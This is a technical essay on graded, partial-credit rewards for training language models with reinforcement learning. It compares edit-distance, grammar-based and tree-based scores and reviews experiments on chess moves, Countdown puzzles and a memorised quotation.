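For arithmetic puzzles, a solver has to build the list of valid answers by trying every expression and keeping those that hit the target. With each number used once and four operators, there are 192 expressions for three numbers, 7,680 for four, 430,080 for five and about 31 million for six. The solver needs to do this only once per prompt, but as puzzles grow, the computation needed to list solutions becomes a problem well before the computation needed to measure distances.

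For program code, where no such list is possible, a trainer could instead search outwards from the model's output, running the tests on every string one edit away, then two edits away. This soon becomes impractical. A 200-character program written with 95 printable characters has about 38,000 strings one edit away and about 724 million two edits away, by the counting formula from Norouzi and colleagues.

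### The nearest string that a grammar allows

A grammar can describe infinitely many strings with a few rules. For arithmetic, the rules might be that an expression is a number, two expressions joined by an operator, or an expression in brackets. Programming languages and data formats mostly define their notation with this kind of grammar, called a context-free grammar.

In 1972 Alfred Aho and Thomas Peterson showed how to take a context-free grammar and find the valid string nearest to a given input, without listing the valid strings. Their minimum-distance error-correcting parser adds rules to the grammar for wrong, missing and extra symbols, and counts each such error as one edit. The enlarged grammar accepts every string, and the parser looks for the parse that uses the fewest error rules. That number is the edit distance from the input to the nearest valid string, and undoing the errors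 produces that string.

In the puzzle with target 22, one edit can repair the malformed "3*(5+7" in two ways. Adding a closing bracket gives "3*(5+7)", which equals 36. Deleting the opening bracket gives "3*5+7", which equals 22 and solves the puzzle. Both repairs are equally good under the grammar because it describes notation and not arithmetic. For the same reason, "3+5*7" has distance 0 because it already parses, even though it equals 38 and doesn't solve the puzzle.

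A grammar-based distance can therefore rank outputs that break the grammar, but not outputs that parse and are invalid for other reasons. For program code, it could reward balanced brackets but not defined variables or passed tests. Scores based on an ordinary parser, which some code-training experiments use, have the same limit.

### What the exact distance costs

Filling in the table for two strings of length $n$ takes about $n^2$ steps, and the known improvements are slight. *Beat O(n^2 / log^2 n) for edit distance*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, lists Masek and Paterson's 1980 algorithm as the fastest known for a fixed alphabet, with a running time of $n^2/\log^2 n$. No known exact algorithm runs in $n^{1.99}$ or any other power below 2.

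Until October 2026, theorists' standard explanation for this relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH is roughly the conjecture that, for logic formulas with $N$ true-or-false variables and long enough clauses, no algorithm can do much better than trying all $2^N$ assignments. To connect this to edit distance, theorists split the variables into two halves, each with about $2^{N/2}$ assignments. One can encode the two lists of assignments as two strings of roughly that length, whose edit distance can be used to tell whether some pair of half-assignments satisfies the formula. An algorithm that computed the edit distance between strings of length $n$ in $n^{1.9}$ steps would then solve the formula in about $2^{0.95N}$ steps, which SETH rules out.

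OpenAI refuted SETH with an algorithm that is far faster than $2^N$ for every fixed clause length. The refutation removes this reason for believing in the quadratic limit but does not provide a faster algorithm for edit distance. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

The older argument also has an intermediate step that could hold without SETH. This step is the claim that quadratic time is needed to solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of 0–1 vectors contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same place. Gorbachev assumes this claim directly and writes that it "still stands", though the remark is about the fall of a different hypothesis. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) derives the limit from a newer assumption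 about a special family of formulas. The clauses in these formulas grow longer as $N$ grows, and OpenAI's algorithm has a guarantee only for clauses of fixed length. If the assumption holds, no deterministic algorithm can compute exact edit distance in time $n^c$ for any $c$ below 2, even for strings of zeros and ones. But SETH fell after about 25 years of scrutiny, and this assumption has been scrutinized for only months, so the limit is much less secure than it seemed in September.

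None of this matters much for rewards on short outputs. Comparing two 200-character strings takes 40,000 cells, which is trivial next to the computation needed to generate them. For longer outputs, the trainer can save time because only near misses earn much credit. An algorithm that Gorbachev describes takes on the order of $N + k^2$ steps for strings of total length $N$ at distance $k$. For two 5,000-character programs that differ by five edits, that is about 10,000 steps instead of 25 million. The trainer can stop once $k$ passes some cap and give no credit to anything further away. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also includes an almost-linear algorithm for approximating edit distance, which Gorbachev says can get within any fixed percentage of the true distance.

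Edit distance to a grammar takes longer to compute. Aho and Peterson's method takes time proportional to $n^3$, so a 5,000-character program needs about 125 billion steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the grammar. In 2016 Bringmann, Grandoni, Saha and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent to about 2.82. In 2022 Chi, Duan, Xie and Zhang lowered it to $(3+\omega)/2$, where $\omega$ is the exponent for multiplying matrices. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, which lowers the exponent to 2.625 and the count for the same program to about 5 billion. These figures are theoretical, and for programs of this length the overhead of fast matrix multiplication would probably cancel the reduction in steps.

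### Characters, tokens and trees

A language model usually writes tokens rather than single characters, so an edit distance in tokens is closer to the number of wrong choices it made. Norouzi and colleagues measured edit distance in vocabulary items for this kind of model. The drawback is that all wrong tokens count the same. If a tool call needs the value "true", writing "True" is a capitalisation error, while writing "false" reverses the meaning. Their distances from "true" are 1 and 4 in characters, but both are 1 in tokens if each word is one token. Character distance works less well for numbers, since 1999 and 2000 differ by only 1 but have no digit in common, which makes their distance 4.

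Both units ignore structure, which is a weakness in arithmetic and code. A parser turns an expression into a syntax tree with operators at the branching points and numbers at the tips. In "(35+19)-44", the minus sign is at the root, with the sum on its left branch and 44 on its right. Malformed text has no tree, so the distance between trees can be measured only for outputs that parse.

The standard tree edit distance counts the nodes one has to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. A simpler version, designed for arithmetic puzzles, lays one tree over the other and compares them position by position from the root down. Write $\ell(T)$ for the label at the root of a tree $T$, $T_L$ and $T_R$ for its left and right branches, and $|T|$ for its number of nodes. Then

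$$d(T,S) = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } T \text{ is empty} \\ |T| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty} \\ [\ell(T) \neq \ell(S)] + a(T,S) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term $a(T,S)$ is the cost of matching the branches. Normally it pairs left with left and right with right:

$$a(T,S) = d(T_L,S_L) + d(T_R,S_R).$$

The order of the operands doesn't matter in addition or multiplication, so if both roots are plus signs or both are multiplication signs, the program also tries the crossed pairing $d(T_L,S_R) + d(T_R,S_L)$ and keeps the smaller total.

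Suppose the task is to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, and the model outputs "(35+19)-44", which equals 10. One solution is "(35+19)+44". The two expression trees have the same left branch, 35+19, and the same right branch, 44. Only the operator at the root differs, so the distance is 1.

The swap rule matters if the model writes "(19+35)-44" instead. The roots still add 1 to the distance, and the crossed pairing adds nothing for the left branches, so the distance stays at 1. In characters, this answer is five edits from "(35+19)+44". But if the solver's list contains every ordering of every solution, it also includes "(19+35)+44", and the swap rule never changes the minimum distance. In practice, the rule lets the solver store only one ordering of each solution, which keeps the list short.

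Comparing trees position by position overstates the error when a piece is missing. For example, "35+19" leaves out the 44 in "35+(19+44)". The standard tree distance between them is 2, for inserting a plus sign and a number. The position-by-position distance is 3, because the 19 is where the solution has a plus sign, so it also counts as a wrong label.

For expressions this small, either distance takes almost no time to compute, but syntax trees of programs can have thousands of nodes. When every edit counts as 1, the best algorithm for the standard distance has a running time with the same exponent as the one for grammars, currently 2.625. When edits can have arbitrary weights, theorists had argued that cubic time was unavoidable unless some algorithm could find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network with an exponent below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic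 APSP* (2026) gives an algorithm with an exponent slightly below 3, so that argument no longer holds either.

### Close in spelling, far from the rules

Edit distance and closeness to legality can disagree much more than they do for "Qh4" and "Qh5". Suppose White could castle on the king's side if a black bishop weren't attacking f1, a square the king has to cross. Castling would break only one rule, yet "O-O" gets the maximum normalised distance of 1, just as it does in the opening position. As a first move, "Nf8" would send a knight across the whole board onto Black's bishop, but its normalised distance is only 1/3 because "Nf3" is legal.

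The score for the same castling mistake also depends on which other moves happen to be legal and on how the model writes moves. If castling on the queen's side is legal, "O-O" is two insertions from "O-O-O" and its distance drops to 2/5. If the model writes moves as pairs of squares, castling becomes "e1g1", one character from the legal rook move "h1g1", and the distance is 1/4.

The nearest valid answer may also differ from the intended one. If rooks on a1 and f1 can both reach d1, the move "Rd1" is ambiguous, and chess notation requires "Rad1" or "Rfd1". Each is one insertion away from "Rd1". The tie doesn't affect the reward, which depends only on the distance.

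In a tool call, the nearest valid answer can differ from the one the user wants. Suppose a user wants a booking for 13 April 2027 and the model writes "2027-13-04", with the day and month reversed. The intended date, "2027-04-13", is four edits away. "2027-12-04" is only one edit away and passes any check that the date exists, but it would book the user for December. This is partly a flaw in the checker, which accepts any real date. Still, partial credit based on edit distance would score "2027-13-04" as a near miss because it is close to the wrong date.

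### More valid answers, more credit for anything

Adding an answer to the valid set can lower an output's distance to the nearest valid answer but never raise it. In the opening position of chess, 60 of the 64 moves written as "N" followed by a square are illegal. Of these, 36 are one edit from a legal move, either by changing a character or by dropping the "N" to leave a pawn move. The average normalised distance for the 60 is 0.47. If "Nf3" were the only legal move, 14 of the 63 illegal knight moves would be one edit away, and the average would be 0.59. A model that picked squares at random would therefore earn more partial credit in the opening position, even though it chose squares the same way in both cases.

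Any part of this extra credit that all outputs for a prompt share cancels out of the advantages, but illegal moves still crowd onto the same few scores. The mean partial credit over many prompts can also rise from one batch to the next just because the later batch has positions with more legal moves.

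## How partial credit restores a signal when every sample fails

An entire training run can consist of all-fail groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. The remedy was to start from an easier task and check beforehand that groups contained a mix of outcomes. Partial credit changes the scores while keeping the same task.

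### Eight failures, scored both ways

Suppose a chess model samples eight first moves for White and none is legal. Four break off after one letter ("e", "d", "c" and "h"), three are near misses ("Nf4", "Nf5" and "Bc4"), and one is castling ("O-O"). Frisoni and colleagues' reward gives −1 to each broken-off move, 0.167 to each near miss and −0.5 to castling. The rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.54.

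| Outputs | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, d, c, h | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.93 each | −0.57 each |
| Nf4, Nf5, Bc4 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | +1.23 each | +0.76 each |
| O-O | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The binary reward produces no update. The graded reward makes the near misses more likely and the broken-off moves less likely. Castling scores low but gets an advantage of 0, because the four malformed outputs lower the group average to castling's score. In a later group of four near misses and four castling attempts, castling would get an advantage of −1.

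Most of the signal in this group comes from the penalty for malformed text. A cruder reward of −1 for malformed outputs and 0 for everything else would give advantages of −1 and +1. Its variance would be 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the full reward. The remaining seventh of the variance comes from edit distance, which separates castling from the near misses.

### From near misses to a legal move

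None of the eight samples was the legal move "Nf3", so the update can raise that move's probability only through the characters it shares with "Nf4" and "Nf5". Suppose the policy starts a move with "N" 20% of the time, follows it with "f" 30% of the time, and then writes "3" 1% of the time. It writes "Nf3" 0.06% of the time, so about one group of eight in 200 contains it. If training raises the first two probabilities to 60% and 80% and leaves the third unchanged, the probability of "Nf3" grows eightfold to 0.48%, and about one group in 26 contains it.

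The third figure may fall, though. Rewarding "Nf4" and "Nf5" also makes "4" and "5" more likely after "Nf", which leaves less probability for other tokens. If "3" drops from 1% to 0.1%, the policy ends up producing "Nf3" less often than at the start. So partial credit helps when the policy learns the shared part of the answer faster than it learns the wrong part.

Once a legal move appears in a group, it has the highest reward. If the other seven samples are near misses that all score 0.167, the legal move "Nf3" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as under a binary reward, because GRPO's standardisation produces the same advantages whenever one sample scores higher than seven tied ones. The near misses that training had been favouring then lose probability. If the group still contains malformed outputs, however, near misses can keep a positive advantage despite the legal move. According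 to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training may stall on partly correct outputs when they are much more likely than fully correct ones.

Partial credit cannot help if all the failures get the same reward. Eight copies of "Nf4" produce no update, and neither do eight different moves that are each one character away from a legal move. Partial credit also fails if the policy is so unlikely to produce the missing piece that a valid output would remain unlikely during the run, however much the rest improved.

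Some graded rewards still give no signal when every sample fails. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried two methods that score each intermediate step by how much it changes the chance of finishing correctly. When every continuation fails, that chance is zero before and after the step, so every step scores zero. Both methods failed. For one method, they also used stronger models that could solve the task to estimate the chance of finishing. This gave non-zero scores on half or more of the steps, but the trained model still never succeeded and often degenerated into repeating characters.

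An edit distance to the correct path would not have this particular weakness, because it compares the output with a known answer and needs no successful attempt. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test one. They succeeded by mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, and using an ordinary outcome reward. The choice of easy examples mattered a lot, because some taught habits that didn't solve the original task. Training on graphs with two long branches taught the model to explore two branches and stop, and training on graphs with five very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching.

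### Why a small spread of rewards slows training

All-fail groups are the extreme case of a more general problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a ceiling on how strongly a prompt can pull on the policy's parameters. Write $V(x)$ for the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation of the reward over everything the policy might write. Then

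$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the output length and $\gamma(x)$ measures how sensitive the network's token scores are to its parameters. The level of the reward does not enter. A policy that gets uniformly terrible scores has as small a gradient as one that gets uniformly excellent ones.

For a binary reward, a policy that is right half the time has $\sigma = 0.5$, and one that is right once in a thousand attempts has $\sigma \approx 0.03$. The ceiling on the gradient is about a sixth as high for the second policy as for the first. The true gradient shrinks even faster, roughly in proportion to the success rate, because only valid outputs contribute to it.

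Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a statement about training time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average over prompts of } \sigma(x)^2\Big)^{-1/3}$$

at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to progress on any measure, including the true goal, however well the training reward agrees with that goal.

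Some of the graded reward's variance in the chess group above is just scale. Squeezed from its full range of 2.5 points into a range of width 1, the reward has a variance of about 0.05, which is still infinitely better than the binary reward's 0. (GRPO's division by the spread partly compensates when the spread is small.)

A useful reward needs both variance and accuracy, and partial credit deliberately gives up accuracy to gain variance. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of output pairs that the training reward ranks the same way as the true goal. If the true goal is legality, all eight illegal moves tie, so a reward that scores any two of them differently is wrong about that pair. The graded chess reward separates 19 of the 28 pairs, so its accuracy on this group is 32%. The binary reward scores all eight moves the same, so its accuracy is 100%, but it provides no training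 signal.

Razin and colleagues tested whether giving up some accuracy in a reward can be worthwhile if its scores are more spread out. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO on general instructions, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true goal. They compared several less accurate rewards with one that ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores together. The model improved much more slowly with the squeezed reward. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the less accurate rewards beat training directly on the true goal. But with longer training, its true score levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Across the rewards they tried, variance correlated with early improvement on the true goal at 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94.

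They also proved that no reward is best for every starting model, because the same reward can give different scores to one model's likely outputs and similar scores to another's. Likewise, partial credit that distinguishes malformed moves from near misses helps a policy that produces both, but it doesn't help a policy that produces only near misses with the same score.

Partial credit relies on the hope that a real language model will generalise from a near miss such as "Nf4" to a valid answer such as "Nf3". The proofs about accuracy and starting models leave this out. They assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each complete output, so making "Nf4" more likely can only take probability away from "Nf3". The experiments did use real language models, but with human-preference rewards and no exact rules.

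Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyze how many scored outputs are needed to train a simplified kind of language model. If the model already gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the number grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. If the model essentially never produces the right answer, the number can grow exponentially with the answer's length when the reward judges only the finished output. Rewarding individual steps avoids this exponential growth.

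Edit distance lies between these two kinds of reward. It gives one score at the end, but the score carries information about the parts. Someone guessing a 10-character password over an alphabet of 32 has about $10^{15}$ possibilities to try if the only feedback is right or wrong. If a score counts the correct positions, they can work out one position at a time, in at most 320 attempts. Training on a fixed target string is close to this ideal case.

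### Learning one sentence

Clay and colleagues tested that case with their film quotation, a 68-character line about a box of chocolates. Their graded reward was $1 - D/n$, where $D$ is the edit distance to the quotation and $n$ is the length of the longer string. Their binary reward could also take intermediate values, because an output that contained the quotation plus other text lost up to half its reward.

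| Model | Before training | After binary reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each model produced the quotation. The result for Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest published case of an edit-distance reward successfully training a language model that almost never succeeded at first. At its starting rate, 96% of groups of eight samples would have contained no success. The largest model never produced the quotation before training and didn't learn it with either reward, so partial credit let training work from lower starting rates but didn't remove the need for some initial success. The starting rate alone didn't determine the final rate, since the two smallest models began at similar rates and finished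 42 percentage points apart.

Edit distance gives different scores to almost any two wrong sentences, yet the 8-billion-parameter model made no progress. The length of its answers may explain this. An output of $L$ characters, with $L$ above 68, needs at least $L-68$ deletions, so its reward is at most $68/L$. A 680-character answer can't score above 0.1 even if it contains the exact quotation. If the model gave long answers, its rewards would have bunched together near zero, and the remaining differences would have depended more on length than on similarity to the quotation.

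Before training with either reward, Clay and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of each model on data in which the quotation made up a fifth of the examples. For Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the starting rate to 14%. Binary training then raised it to 98.7%, while edit-distance training led to a lower final rate. They suspect that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the string exactly right, and the reward values support this. The target has no capitals or punctuation, so writing it as an ordinary English sentence, with a capital, a comma, an apostrophe and a full stop, puts it four edits away but still earns 0.94. One wrong letter earns 0.985. The binary reward gives nothing for either. Binary training didn't always do better, since the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reached 100% with both rewards.

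If graded rewards are better for starting and binary ones for finishing, it makes sense to switch from one to the other during training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, did this with programs for a puzzle game written in an invented language, giving partial credit for each test passed instead of for edit distance. Their 4-billion-parameter model had solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each, and training with the binary reward stagnated. Partial credit raised the share of tests passed but levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched to the binary reward from that checkpoint. The model made almost no visible progress for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all the problems. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never produced a full solution, so the binary stage had no successes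 to reward.

### A separate test that credited reasoning steps

Clay and colleagues' most striking results come from a mathematics test that did not involve edit distance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy a quadratic equation. Training with a binary reward raised the model's accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2%, while training with a graded reward raised it to 92.2%.

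For the graded reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked the written solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The values increased so that the policy would not settle for the easy early steps. The correct answer, 117, earned 1. The answer 118 earned 0.6 because it results from doing everything right except subtracting a solution counted twice. Edit distance would give 118 the same credit as 119 or 177, which are also one digit off but reflect no particular understanding of the problem.

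This is good evidence that a rich enough reward can overcome a lack of successes, but building that reward required a complete understanding of one problem. As with the chess reward, the mean reward can also rise when the model produces no more valid outputs than before. In a version of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained *not* to give the correct answer, the average graded reward rose to about 0.6, the score a policy would get by always answering 118, while the share of correct answers stayed at zero.

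### Countdown and the distance between expression trees

Arithmetic puzzles like the one with target 22, known as Countdown puzzles, are a harder test of distance-based credit than a fixed quotation, because the answer changes with every prompt. A student project in a Stanford reinforcement learning course compared two rewards on these puzzles. It used RLOO with groups of eight and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on 1,000 worked examples.

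The baseline gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that parsed and 0 for malformed text, so it was binary apart from a small format reward. The graded version added credit for closeness:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct} \\ 0.1 + 0.5\,e^{-d/\tau} & \text{wrong, but uses the right numbers} \\ 0.1 & \text{wrong in other ways, but parses} \\ 0 & \text{malformed.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the position-by-position tree distance to the nearest correct expression. The condition on the numbers is a gate that was added after the policy earned credit with trivial expressions in early runs. The decay parameter $\tau$ sets how quickly credit falls as $d$ increases. With $\tau = 1$, credit is concentrated on expressions one edit from correct, and with $\tau = 4$ it extends to expressions much further from correct.

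| | Reward at $d=1$ | Reward at $d=4$ | Pass@1 | Mean of pass@1 to pass@16 | Overtakes the baseline at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.10 | 57.8% | 69.9% | – |
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.11 | 50.1% | 67.8% | 16 samples |
| $\tau = 2$ | 0.40 | 0.17 | 54.0% | 72.3% | 4 samples |
| $\tau = 3$ | 0.46 | 0.23 | 52.6% | 67.7% | not by 16 |
| $\tau = 4$ | 0.49 | 0.28 | 51.5% | 68.7% | 11 samples |

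The baseline beat every graded reward at pass@1, but the best graded run did better at pass@16, scoring 77.4% against the baseline's 72.7%. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 32.8% at pass@1 and 75.6% at pass@16. Baseline training therefore made the model much more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes, but slightly reduced the number it solved within 16 attempts. Graded training with $\tau=2$ improved reliability less but did not reduce that number.

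The student's explanation is that partial credit kept the policy searching. Responses from the $\tau=2$ model contained an average of 29.7 intermediate equations, against 25.9 for the baseline, and included more distinct correct solutions per puzzle. However, only 93.2% of the model's equations were right, against 97.8% for the baseline, and it reached correct answers after an arithmetic slip nearly twice as often. These counts are approximate because they come from simple pattern matching on the text.

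The $\tau$ sweep is weak evidence for any particular setting. Only one of the four graded runs had a higher mean than the baseline, and results did not vary smoothly with $\tau$. If $\tau=3$ did poorly because the decay was too slow, $\tau=4$ should have done worse, but its mean was higher. With one run per setting, this irregularity may be noise. The test also had only 50 puzzles, so the 4.8-point gap at pass@16 is a difference of between two and three puzzles. Picking the best $\tau$ on those same puzzles also favours the graded reward.

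A recheck on 400 fresh puzzles partly addresses this. The baseline's lead at pass@1 shrank to half a point (28.6% against 28.1%), while the graded model led from pass@2 onward and was 3.75 points ahead at pass@16. Its advantage in coverage is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of the original 50 puzzles. It could still be due to chance differences between the two training runs, which the recheck did not repeat. Accuracy on the new puzzles was also lower than expected. The baseline had solved 37% of the four-number puzzles in the first test, so even a set made up entirely of those would not explain a score of 28.6%, and the new puzzles must have been harder in some other way.

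### Five numbers instead of four

In the first Countdown test, the starting model's pass@8 was 70%, so about 30% of groups of eight would have contained no correct answer, and the baseline could learn from most of the rest. The same project also trained and tested on puzzles with five numbers, where the starting model's pass@16 was only 4.3%, so more than 95% of groups would have contained no correct answer.

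| Five-number puzzles | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.41% | 4.28% |
| Baseline reward | 0.16% | 1.81% |
| Graded reward, $\tau = 2$ | 0.98% | 5.02% |

The baseline's mean reward stayed at 0.1 for the whole run, which is what a policy earns if its outputs always parse but are never correct. Almost none of the samples were correct, so the format reward was practically the only signal to learn from. The graded reward rose above 0.1, collapsed around step 60 and then began to recover.

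The variance argument predicts this pattern, but the effect is tiny. On 50 puzzles, a pass@16 of 5% means two or three puzzles solved. Nearly all of the rise in the graded reward must have come from near misses, because correct answers at a rate of about 1% can add only about 0.01 to the mean. On six-number puzzles, every version of the model scored zero. All of these runs lasted just 100 steps, and performance on the smaller puzzles was still improving when they ended. A larger model would start with fewer all-fail groups on five-number puzzles and might need partial credit less there.

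### Rewarding a close value instead of a close expression

Another student on the same course also used a graded reward on Countdown, and got nearly the opposite result. This reward measured how close the expression's *value* came to the target $T$. A wrong answer with value $v$ earned

$$0.1 + \frac{0.08}{1 + |v - T|}.$$

Here, partial credit improved single attempts but not coverage. Pass@1 rose from 41.2% with the baseline reward to 50.4% with the graded one, while pass@16 fell from 63.6% to 62.0%.

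Rewards based on edit distance and on numerical error can rank failures differently. Suppose the puzzle is to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, and the solution is "3*5+7". The expression "3*7+5" equals 26, which is 4 too high, while "3*5-7" equals 8, which is 14 too low. But "3*5-7" is closer to the solution in edit distance, because it has one wrong operator and "3*7+5" has two numbers in the wrong places.

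| Wrong answer | Value | Value-based reward | Tree distance | Tree-based reward ($\tau=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*7+5 | 26 | 0.116 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 3*5-7 | 8 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.40 |

Tree distance favours expressions structured like a solution, and a puzzle may have several solutions with different structures, so different attempts can earn credit for approaching different ones. Closeness in value gives all attempts the same goal. The student found that answers from the value-trained model nearly always opened with the same plan, to get close to the target using basic operations, so when the plan failed once, it tended to fail in all 16 attempts. That would explain the flat pass@16. The student attributes it to a loss of randomness in the policy, but the value-trained policy ended with slightly higher entropy (a measure of how varied its token choices are) than the baseline, which doesn't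 quite fit that explanation.

The size of the credit is another possible explanation. A whole-number answer that misses by one earns 0.14 under the value-based reward, while an expression one edit from correct earns 0.40 under the tree-based reward. RLOO does not divide advantages by the spread of rewards in a group, so the value-based credit only weakly separates samples when they all fail, and it has little effect once a group contains a correct answer. The tree-based credit is large enough to compete with the reward for a correct answer, which may be why it somewhat reduced accuracy on single attempts.

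The value-based project also trained with groups half the size (four samples) and a KL coefficient 50 times larger (0.05). Smaller groups are more likely to contain only failures, so its baseline had more to gain from partial credit. Malhotra and Ding's *Making RLOO Learn From Better Signals* reports a pass@4 of 59% and a pass@8 of 69% for a similar starting model on the same task. That implies that every sample fails in about 41% of groups of four and 31% of groups of eight.

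They also found that in 75 of 800 responses, the model wrote a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. A checker that reads only the final answer gives these responses no credit, so some groups that count as all-fail contain a correct solution. A trainer could reward that solution exactly, without measuring edit distance.

The two student projects are hard to compare mainly because their baselines differ so much. With nominally the same model, task and baseline reward, pass@1 after training was 41.2% in the value-based project, 49.6% for Malhotra and Ding, and 57.8% in the tree-based project. This range of more than 16 points is larger than the effect of partial credit in either project. The value-based reward's 50.4% is higher than its own project's baseline, about the same as Malhotra and Ding's, and well below the tree-based project's. Malhotra and Ding warn that their test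 set is small and that they ran most conditions with too few random seeds for strong statistical claims, and the same caution applies to the other two. Testing whether closeness in structure favours coverage and closeness in value favours single attempts would take several runs of each reward from the same starting checkpoint, with the same group size and KL coefficient.

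## When partial credit holds the model at near misses

Partial credit can help a policy get past the stage where every output fails, but then slow its learning. Suppose a group of eight first moves contains the valid move "Nf3", four copies of the near miss "Nf4", and three malformed moves that stop after one letter ("e", "d" and "c"). Under Frisoni and colleagues' reward, the group's rewards have a mean of −0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.70.

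| Output | Graded reward | GRPO advantage, each | GRPO advantage, total | Advantage under binary reward, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nf3 (one) | 1 | +1.67 | +1.67 | +2.65 |
| Nf4 (four) | 0.167 | +0.48 | +1.91 | −0.38 |
| e, d, c | −1 | −1.20 | −3.59 | −0.38 |

The four near misses have a larger total advantage than the valid move, whose own advantage is lower than under a binary reward. Under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, partial credit raises the valid move's advantage from 1.00 to 1.33, but the near misses' total is still higher, at 1.52.

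Near misses have a positive advantage because malformed moves lower the average reward. With this reward function, training keeps making near misses more likely as long as there are more than about 0.7 malformed outputs for every valid one. Training also makes malformed outputs rarer, but this may not fix the problem because the valid move can become rarer too.

### How a middling output absorbs probability

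Shang, Strauss and colleagues develop a theory of this effect in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Their policy answers a single prompt by choosing from a fixed list of outputs. Each output has a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the simplest version the outputs are unrelated, so an update from one output doesn't directly move another's logit. Training then changes each logit at the rate

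$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A(y),$$

where $A(y)$ is the output's reward minus the policy's average reward. The probability $\pi(y)$ appears because the policy writes likely outputs more often and so gets more updates from them. An output with a small advantage can therefore outgrow one with a large advantage if it is likely enough.

In one simulation, the best output earns 1, a middling output earns 0.8 and three bad outputs each earn −1. The middling output starts with a probability of 50% and the best output with 5%, 10% or 15%. When the best output starts at 5%, the average reward is initially 0, so each output's advantage equals its reward.

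1. The middling output's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the best output's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The best output has the highest advantage, yet its probability falls at first, because the middling output's growth increases the total by which softmax divides.
2. The middling output takes over. Suppose it reaches 98%, with 1% for the best output and 1% for the bad ones. The average reward is now 0.784, so the middling output's advantage is only 0.016 and the best output's is 0.216. Multiplied by their probabilities, these give growth rates of about 0.016 and 0.002. Learning has slowed to a crawl, and the middling output is still growing faster.
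3. The best output starts to catch up only when the bad outputs have become much rarer than it is.

The stall lasted longer when the best output had a lower starting probability. When the middling output earned −1 instead of 0.8, the policy moved directly to the best output.

This complicates the variance-based argument for partial credit. At the 5% start, the reward's variance is 0.82 with credit for the middling output and 0.19 without it, yet the policy learns more slowly with the credit. With credit, the variance collapses later, once the policy writes almost nothing but the middling output.

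The accompanying theorem bounds the training time needed for the average reward to exceed the middling output's reward. If the best output starts with probability $p$, this time is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with credit for the middling output, and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ without it. The difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so credit for a middling output can delay training arbitrarily long.

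The theorem is weaker than that sounds. $p$ would have to shrink by a factor of $10^{13}$ for the ratio between the two bounds to grow tenfold, although the true delay may exceed the bound. The assumptions are also narrow. With the simulation's rewards, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad outputs with a total between 4% and 8%, so the policy must start out producing the middling output more than 90% of the time. The simulations are better evidence that stalling happens from ordinary starting points. They use exact gradients, which average over every possible output, but Shang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on samples.

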